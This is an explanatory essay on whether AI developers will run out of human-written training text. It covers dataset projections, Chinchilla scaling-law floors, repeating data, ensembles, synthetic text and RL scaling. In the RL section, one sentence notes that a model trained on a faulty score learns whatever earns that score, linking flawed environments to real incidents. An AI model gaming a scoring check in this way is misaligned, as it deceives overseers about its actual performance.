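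Developers can use up the stock of human text with much less computing power by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule calls for. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five takes √5, or 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power. That is about a year's growth, so the projected date for running out moves to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

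### The first forecast and why the date moved

The first version of the work gave a much earlier date. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated a median exhaustion date of 2024 for high-quality text, with almost no chance of its lasting past 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. High-quality text meant text that had passed some human filter, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that many readers had recommended. They estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of it, or 11 trillion tokens.

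Two findings from 2023 changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text a few times with little harm, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings multiply the stock by 10 to 25. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the text lasts 2.6 to 3.7 years longer, which accounts for most of the shift in the projected run-out date from 2024 to 2028.

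The 2022 forecast was partly right. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so datasets did outgrow the estimated 11 trillion roughly on schedule. But developers did not run out of usable text, because by then they had learned to use text that the estimate had classed as low-quality. Datasets could likewise outgrow the estimate of 300 trillion without developers running out. The amount of usable text depends on what developers know how to do with it, which is why the estimate grew about thirtyfold in two years with hardly any new writing.

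The 2022 team also polled some of their colleagues and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040 at about 20%, a figure that is quoted less often. So they were nearly certain that good text would run out within a few years, but thought it would probably not matter much. They later sounded more worried. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the team, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck" and that developers who hit it could no longer scale up their models efficiently. The 2024 paper still concluded that developers would probably get round it.

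### What developers have used since

Two years of disclosures can now be used to check the demand side. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's list, and the 2026 figure comes from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Year | Projection at 2.4× (trillion tokens) | Projection at 3.7× | Largest disclosed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 10 | 18 (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 | 37 | 36 (Qwen3) |
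| 2026 | 58 | 137 | 33 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

Demand for training data exceeded the 2.4-fold projection in 2025 and then stopped growing. Other 2026 models used less. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, though the same text would come to over 15 trillion tokens with other developers' tokenizers. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

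The table leaves out Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is more than four times any other and looks like an estimate rather than a disclosed number. If it were right, OpenAI would have trained on half the usable stock of text by August 2025.

These totals also overstate the demand for human writing, because they include text that models wrote. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family of models, came with about 21.6 terabytes of training data, only a quarter of which is web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is mathematics, code, reasoning, planning and rewritten text. Few developers publish enough to calculate the same fraction for their models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 releases of open models and found that 37 disclosed the size of their training data, but only three adequately disclosed the kinds of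 text and only two the languages. DeepSeek's disclosure score fell over its last three releases.

The largest datasets in the table have stopped growing, but this may not mean that text is running out. Though *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human data as increasingly scarce, 33 trillion tokens is only about a ninth of the estimated usable stock. If developers are short of text, either the stock is much smaller than estimated or the remaining text isn't worth the effort of using. Developers may also have preferred to spend their computing power on RL. OpenAI and Google published no dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so the biggest American companies may have kept growing their datasets without disclosing it.

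If the calculation restarts from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, training datasets reach the size of the stock of human text at the end of 2028 if growth returns to 2.4-fold a year, or in late 2031 if it is 1.5-fold a year. The slower rate is close to the average growth of the largest disclosed dataset since 2024. Both dates are within the published range. If datasets stay at their current size, they will not use up the stock.

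The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower estimate of the stock, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes models as approaching that limit. This estimate is close to the 2022 figure and hard to reconcile with disclosed datasets more than three times as large, unless most of their text is repeated, synthetic or low-quality.

### Text the count leaves out, and text it shouldn't include

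The largest omission is private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate it platform by platform. Facebook's three billion users write about one post and five comments a month each, which comes to something like 10 trillion tokens a year and 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, so scaling up by traffic gives 3,000 trillion tokens for all such platforms. The same method gives 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, and the geometric mean of the four is 760 trillion. Messaging apps add about another quadrillion. (That figure is a little low, since the paper converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7.)

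Adding all of this to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay exhaustion by only roughly a year and a half. In practice the delay would be shorter, because most of the writing is chat, rival companies hold it, and training on people's private messages would be a grave breach of privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* gives a far larger estimate. The non-profit, which builds tools for using private data, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data and that the rest exceeds 180 zettabytes and doubles every two years. Most of those bytes are surely not prose. But even if every four bytes yielded one good token, datasets that started at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year would overtake the growing stock in about 42 years, so even this estimate leaves too little data to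 sustain that growth for a century.

Images and video add less than people expect. Villalobos and colleagues treat an image, or a second of video, as worth about 30 tokens of text. By that measure, ten years of the world's photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and all online video to about a quadrillion. Their inputs for YouTube multiply to three times the total they give, but if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, three times as much data would last only 15 months longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts video at up to ten quadrillion tokens, but warns that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph.

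Speech is an even smaller source. In mid-2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to consider how much text would come from transcribing all of YouTube. The site holds about 150 billion minutes of video. If every minute contained speech at 130 words a minute, the transcripts would come to 24 trillion tokens. Most of the videos are music, game footage and the like, so the real total is well below the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had already used for Llama 3. Filtering would shrink it at least another tenfold.

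The world total also doesn't show how unevenly text is spread across languages. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use as a starting point for training data, but other estimates of its share of the web range from 20% to 59%. If the true share is 20%, the count may have missed so much text in other languages that the stock is 2.25 times larger, in which case it would run out eleven months later.

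The shortage of Chinese text is already a political matter. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half. If Chinese had the same share of usable text, there would be about 4 trillion tokens of it. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, in fields from manufacturing to healthcare, and Chinese publishers have begun to add clauses that forbid AI training. Yet in each of the three years in the table above, a Chinese company trained the model with the largest disclosed dataset. A shortage of text in one language limits what a model knows about the places where people speak it, but a developer can evidently build a strong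 model mostly from text in other languages.

Some of the text in the count is no longer available to AI companies, or was never written by humans. Google's index includes pages whose owners allow search engines but block AI companies. OpenMined describes publishers blocking AI crawlers because chatbots answer readers' questions without sending them to the site, and some publishers trying to damage the models of companies that ignore the blocks. There are no good figures on how much text this removes. If half the usable stock were lost, the text would run out about nine months sooner. The loss in quality could be worse than the loss in volume, because the sites with the most reason to block are those that pay people to write. The index also includes machine-written pages. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek now filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data, and the share it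 has to discard will presumably grow.

### Running out or getting dearer

Narayanan and Kapoor think the question is badly posed. They argue that there is always more training data, but that getting it brings increasing expense, damage to reputation and trouble with regulators. They are right about how a developer would experience a shortage, because these problems would grow long before the text ran out. The process has already started, since DeepSeek's description of its V4 models lists licensed data alongside free public text.

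Developers can always pay people to write new text, which sets a rough ceiling on its price. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words, or 88 trillion tokens, in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of dollars per million tokens. No company would fill a pretraining dataset that way, but one might well pay such prices for a small amount of expert writing in a field where its model is weak. AI companies have so far spent far more on computing power than on data, so they could afford to pay more for text.

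Rising cost could still stop datasets from growing long before the text runs out. A developer who wants 2.4 times as much text every year will soon reach text that costs more than it is worth, and will stop there. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with processor clock speeds in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s, which stopped rising when the makers decided that more speed wasn't worth paying for. In both cases, the earlier trend showed no sign that it was about to end. Narayanan and Kapoor got the timing wrong for text, though. They wrote in 2024 that companies were already using all the readily available sources, but within a year the largest disclosed dataset had doubled.

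On this view, the year the text "runs out" matters less than when developers stop buying more, which depends on how much a model would gain from another trillion tokens.

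## Calculating what a fixed stock of data does to performance

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, another trillion tokens would lower the loss of a model already trained on 15 trillion by about 0.0015. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the law, which is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test it, to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. The law gives the data-limit argument its most exact form because it includes a minimum loss that extra computing power cannot reduce.

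### The law and its floor

The law is:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other five quantities from their runs: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *α* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28.

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from a model too small to represent every pattern in the text. The third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

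If *D* is fixed because the text has run out, and *N* grows without limit, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches *E* + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> without falling below it. The pessimistic argument depends on this asymptote. A developer in this position can keep buying computers, but they reduce only the second term.

The table shows the result for 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and for 300 trillion, Epoch AI's round estimate of the usable stock.

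| Parameters | Loss with 15 trillion tokens | Loss with 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.857 | 1.810 |
| 1 trillion | 1.808 | 1.760 |
| 10 trillion | 1.789 | 1.742 |
| No limit | 1.774 | 1.726 |

Twenty times as much text cuts the data term from about 0.084 to about 0.036, which lowers the loss in every row by 0.048. Text and parameters are partly interchangeable. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 300 trillion tokens reaches almost the same loss as a trillion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens.

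In one respect this calculation weakens the pessimist's case, because the law gives steeply diminishing returns to data and a shortage would cut off only the last and smallest gains. After the first 300 trillion tokens, even an infinite supply of text would lower the loss by only another 0.036, since the loss can't fall below *E*. If progress depended on this loss alone, it would almost stop whether or not the text ran out.

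### How well anyone knows the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, using each dot's position and colour, and got noticeably different constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and by more for larger datasets.

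| Constants | *E* | Data term, 15 trillion tokens | Data term, 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

With the re-estimated constants, twenty times as much text lowers the predicted loss by 0.021 instead of 0.048, and the floor on loss is higher. The original runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so 300 trillion is 600 times the largest.

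The law's advice on how to balance model size and data has held up better than its estimate of the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found by two other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the advice was robust. That ratio is all a developer needs to choose a model size, but forecasting where progress stops requires knowing the floor.

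The level of the floor is much harder to estimate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every combination of constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's computing power, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but better fitting would not remove all of it. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated. The three decimal places in the first table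 make the argument easier to follow, but nobody knows the real floor anywhere near that precisely.

### What a small drop in loss is worth

A drop of 0.048 seems negligible. It means that the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 17.0% to 17.8%.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with a similar amount of computing power. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. The law puts their losses just 0.057 apart, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, and did better on many other tests. Going from 15 to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about four-fifths of that 0.057, and the proportion is nearly the same with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. So training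 on the text that developers have not yet used could noticeably improve a model, even though it would barely lower the loss.

However, the 0.048 does not correspond to a fixed number of points on a current test. Loss weights every token equally, so a wrong digit in a calculation counts no more than an unexpected preposition. A model could become much better at a few difficult steps with hardly any change in its average loss. The average could also fall with little improvement on those steps, if the model mostly gets better at guessing style.

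Loss is still a good guide to ability for models that have only been pretrained. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, plotted benchmark results against loss for models with up to 600 million parameters, and the results fell on a single curve whether the models had trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text. Loss predicts ability less well once RL begins, so the Chinchilla floor limits what a developer can get from pretraining on a given body of text but doesn't determine how much later training can add.

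### Repeating the text

*B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> depends on how the model is trained as well as on the text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, it is the extra loss of a model that sees each token once and stops after a limited number of adjustments. They urged researchers to find training methods with larger exponents, which would make the loss fall faster.

The simplest change is to go through the text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to see how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss ended up only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 16 the gains faded quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the amount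 of new text that repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e<sup>−*R*/15</sup>)]

*U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, sixteen passes to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes to more than 16 times as much. If this held for 15 trillion tokens, endless repetition would make them equivalent to 240 trillion distinct tokens. The Chinchilla data term would then fall from 0.084 to 0.039, nearly as low as it would be with 300 trillion new tokens.

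The formula overestimates performance because it assumes that repetition never does harm. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits, meaning it memorises details of that text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their own runs and noted that their formula didn't account for it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a fourth term to the Chinchilla law for the harm from repeating data. The simplest version of the term is *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*, where *P* is a constant, *R* is the number of repeats, and *N*/*U* is the number of parameters per distinct token. Under this law, for any given number of repeats, a larger model does worse beyond a certain size. They tested the law with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation by training the model it recommended.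 That model had 2.2 billion parameters and made three passes through the data, whereas the plain Chinchilla law recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes. The larger model had the lower loss.

*P* also depended on the training method, in particular on weight decay. Weight decay makes memorising harder by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step, so that parameters stay large only where training on the text keeps increasing them. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength cut *P* by about 70%.

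### Free computing power and 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and computing power is unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, enough for a model of 10 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

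With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra passes through the text first lowered the loss and then raised it. Adding parameters had the same effect, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss under this standard recipe was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes together for each model size. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, every larger model beat the smaller ones, and the losses followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/*N*<sup>1.02</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The loss would therefore approach 3.43 as the model grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of that limit, so a larger model could have done only slightly better.

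Adding models instead of parameters brought the loss below 3.43. An ensemble is a group of models that train separately on the same text and average their predictions. The members had 300 million parameters each and differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they read the text. Three members were enough to beat 3.43, and the loss approached 3.34 as more were added. One theory of why this works is that several clues in a passage may point to the next word, and each model tends to learn only some of them, so different models learn different clues. Members of a large ensemble also need different settings from a single model. With more passes over the text and less weight decay, each member overfitted more, but the ensemble's asymptote fell to 3.27. Increasing the size of the members as well as their number lowered it to 3.17.

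| Training method, all with the same 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 |

Every row uses the same text, so the floor can't depend on the text alone. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the second row and 5.17 times as much to match the last.

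The figure of 5.17 comes from extrapolating twice. The researchers fitted curves to ensembles of up to five models, then fitted another curve to the limits of those curves and took its limit. Most of the gain doesn't depend on this extrapolation, because the best ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. A developer doesn't have to run a whole ensemble afterwards either. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. The asymptote of 3.17 may also be improved on, since *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that adding rephrased versions of the text lowers an ensemble's asymptote by at least 0.12.

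### A different formula for repeated text

The Chinchilla law predicts loss by adding one term for model size and another for data, so it implies that cutting the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes and four amounts of text, and tuned the settings for each of the twenty combinations. They found that the increase was greater for larger models. A small model doesn't have the capacity to make much use of the extra text, so its loss rises only a little without it.

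Their alternative, which they call SoftQ, puts both terms inside one bracket:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + *B*/*U*<sup>*ρ*/(1+*α*)</sup>)<sup>*α*/*ρ*</sup>

Here *ρ* sets how sharply the main limit switches from model size to data. SoftQ and the Chinchilla law both have five constants, so SoftQ doesn't fit better just by having more of them. Its typical error was 0.008, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla law. On Kim and colleagues' results, SoftQ's error was about the same as before, while the Chinchilla law's was 0.040. This is good evidence that the additive formula is wrong when models train on repeated data, although all of these models were small.

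The pessimist's argument still applies under SoftQ, which also has a data floor. As *N* grows without limit, the loss approaches 0.306 + 2.249/*U*<sup>0.125</sup>, with *U* in billions of tokens. For 100 million tokens this gives 3.31, slightly below the 3.35 that Xu and colleagues measured with their largest model. For 15 trillion tokens it gives 0.98, and for 300 trillion 0.77, both far below the Chinchilla law's floor for an infinite amount of text. Losses on different texts with different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable, but SoftQ's ultimate floor of 0.306 would mean a typical probability of 74% for the correct next token, which is hard to believe of ordinary prose. SoftQ is clearly the better formula between 100 and 400 million tokens, but it gives an absurd answer when extended nearly 40,000-fold, to 15 trillion.

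Xu and colleagues also lowered the minimum loss a little further by adding extra copies of the text with random tokens hidden, on top of strong weight decay. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much text. Their largest model's average loss fell by only 0.03, but its loss improved by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and worsened by at least 1 on 5.4%. The most striking benchmark gain, from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it sounds because guessing gets 50%.

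### How far small experiments carry

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million Kim and colleagues used. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that, as the amount of text grew, the losses of all three recipes (standard, strongly regularised and ensemble) fell at almost the same rate. If that continues, the fivefold gain will hold at any scale, but they describe their fits to these results as noisy.

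Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a larger, pretrained model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. Eight copies that each continued training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy that used the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But much of the gain came from better settings. Retuning a single model on the 4 billion tokens raised its average from 30.6% to 35.8%, while the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

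Qin and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They trained models on between 30 million and 30 billion distinct tokens and let the limit on what repetition can add vary with scale, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had fixed it at 15 times the original text. In Qin and colleagues' fit, the number of parameters barely affects this limit, which falls by about a quarter each time the amount of text doubles. Endlessly repeating 200 million tokens adds the equivalent of new text about 22 times the size of the original. For 15 trillion tokens, it adds the equivalent of new text about a fifth the size of the original.

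If that is right, repetition helps least in the cases where developers most need it. But 15 trillion tokens is 500 times the size of the largest corpus in the study, and the fitted exponents are highly uncertain. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the rest, the typical error was about 8%. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.24, nearly as large as the difference between Kim and colleagues' 3.43 and 3.17. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a recipe that already repeats its text, and Qin and colleagues didn't test ensembles.

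Even on the favourable reading, 5.17 times as much text would cover less than two years of growth if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, as they did until 2024. Multiplying a stock of 300 trillion tokens by 5.17 would cut the Chinchilla data term from 0.036 to 0.023.

These methods reduce the lowest loss a model can reach with a fixed stock of text, but it remains well above the loss with unlimited text, which Kim and colleagues' curves put at between 1.89 and 1.96. The improvement from 3.75 to 3.17 covers a little under a third of the distance. Closing the rest would take more text or better methods, and there is probably room for better methods, since people learn language from far fewer words than these models do. A ten-year forecast can reasonably allow for data efficiency to improve by another factor of a few. Over a hundred years, today's lowest loss matters much less than how often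 researchers find new ways to reduce it, and that rate can't be estimated from a scaling law fitted to a single training method.

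## Assessing the ways round a shortage of text

A developer who has run out of new human writing can have models write more training text, train them on tasks that a program can score, let them reason for longer when someone uses them, or let them learn from the results of their actions in the world. Each method replaces some human writing with computing power, so a forecaster needs to know how much each has improved models so far and what would stop further gains.

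### Text that models write

The usual warning about synthetic data goes back to Shumailov and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models degrade over the generations if each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a simple example from their analysis. Someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to the new data, and keeps going. The variance, which measures the curve's spread, shrinks towards zero, until every sample is the same number. With 100 samples per generation, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate loses 1% of the variance each time on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations.

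When models train on text written by earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 1,000 documents that its predecessor wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next model learns nothing about it and later models cannot recover it. A topic that appears in one document in ten will almost certainly survive the first generation, but its frequency changes randomly with each generation and may eventually reach zero too. Any bias speeds this up, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025). A model's tendency to favour typical phrasing is one such bias.

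All this assumes that each generation's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. The reason is easiest to see for a "model" that only estimates an average from *n* numbers with variance *σ*². Its first estimate has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. If each later generation sees only numbers drawn from the previous estimate, it adds a fresh error of the same size, and after *k* generations the error variance is *kσ*²/*n*, which grows without limit. If the old numbers stay in the pool, the new ones make up a half of it in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so their errors count for less and less:

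error variance = (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65 *σ*²/*n*

However many generations follow, the typical error is at most 28% higher than with the real data alone. It is never lower, because numbers drawn from an estimate add only noise. This helps to explain why published results seem to conflict. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse model than real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a proof that collapse persists even in mixtures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers define "collapse" in several ways. Some definitions include any permanent loss of accuracy, while others require the error to keep growing.

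Developers have kept their old datasets, so the scenario in which everything degenerates is unrealistic. The case that matters is training on a mix of real and synthetic text, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also assumes. The question then is whether the synthetic text can improve a model or only add noise.

Synthetic text can help with the shortage if a model rewrites real documents instead of inventing new ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested ten proportions of synthetic text, from none to 100%, mixed with web pages from Common Crawl. For web text rephrased in a cleaner style, a mix of about 30% synthetic and 70% web text worked best at every scale. For textbook-style passages, the best synthetic share was often below 5% in the smaller runs. It rose with scale but generally stayed lower than for rephrased text.

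If 30% were a fixed limit on the synthetic share, rewriting would delay the shortage by only about five months. Seventy trillion tokens of human text would support 30 trillion of synthetic text, making the total 1.43 times as large, and datasets are assumed to grow 2.4-fold a year. But the best share is probably higher when human text is scarce, because the alternative is then to repeat old pages. Human text was scarce in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, where rephrased text lowered the loss. A model rewrote each document in a small fixed collection many times as an encyclopedia article, and the researchers then trained on a mix of originals and rewrites, tuning the share of each. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the web documents.

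### Where the extra information comes from

Sceptics object that a model cannot write down information it does not have, and in one sense they are right. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, nothing computed from a dataset can reveal more about the world than the dataset itself does. A model that was never given last month's rainfall figures cannot produce them through more computation.

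However, the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. The product of two large primes determines the primes, but finding them takes a great deal of computation. Once a computer has found them, writing them down saves later learners the work. Proofs are valuable training data for the same reason, even though every theorem already follows from the axioms. Rewriting web pages probably helps in a similar way on a smaller scale, by spelling out what a small model would otherwise have to work out from one awkward sentence.

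Checking a model's answers adds information from outside the model. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and a checker keeps only the correct solutions, the resulting dataset is entirely correct. Keeping one answer in ten supplies log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about 3.3, bits of information per accepted answer. The next model can then learn from its predecessor's correct solutions instead of its typical output.

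The weak point is the checker. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half are wrong. So a checker that is good enough for today's problems may be useless for the much harder ones that would teach a better model something new. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem, unlike history essays.

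### Training on attempts and scores

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea throughout training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is weighted by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If four of sixteen attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

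A modest number of problems can therefore produce a lot of training material. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 48,000 mathematics problems. Their models made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. But problems become less useful as the model improves, and Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any that their model solved at least 90% of the time. Developers then need harder problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

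Developers also need sound RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a setting to act in and a way to score the result. A model trained on a faulty score learns whatever earns that score. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has several thousand environments. Anthropic has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

RL has nevertheless greatly improved models' abilities while barely changing their loss. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published loss figures for successive models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models, along with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The losses are on a different scale from the Chinchilla ones because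 each company measures them on its own code.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored well below o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* adds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining. This is strong evidence against inferring that capability stops rising when loss stops falling. SemiAnalysis also credits pretraining with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and Google over the same period, so the evidence doesn't show that pretraining is finished.

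The timing of the general speed-up matches the arrival of reasoning models less closely. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth on its index accelerates by 90% in April 2024, which Epoch AI says roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI didn't release o1, its first reasoning model, until late that year.

### How RL gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for RL. They fitted a sigmoid to the share of unseen problems that a model solves:

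*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the share solved at the start, *C* is the computing power spent on RL, *A* is the asymptote, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computing power that yields half the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. In the largest test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

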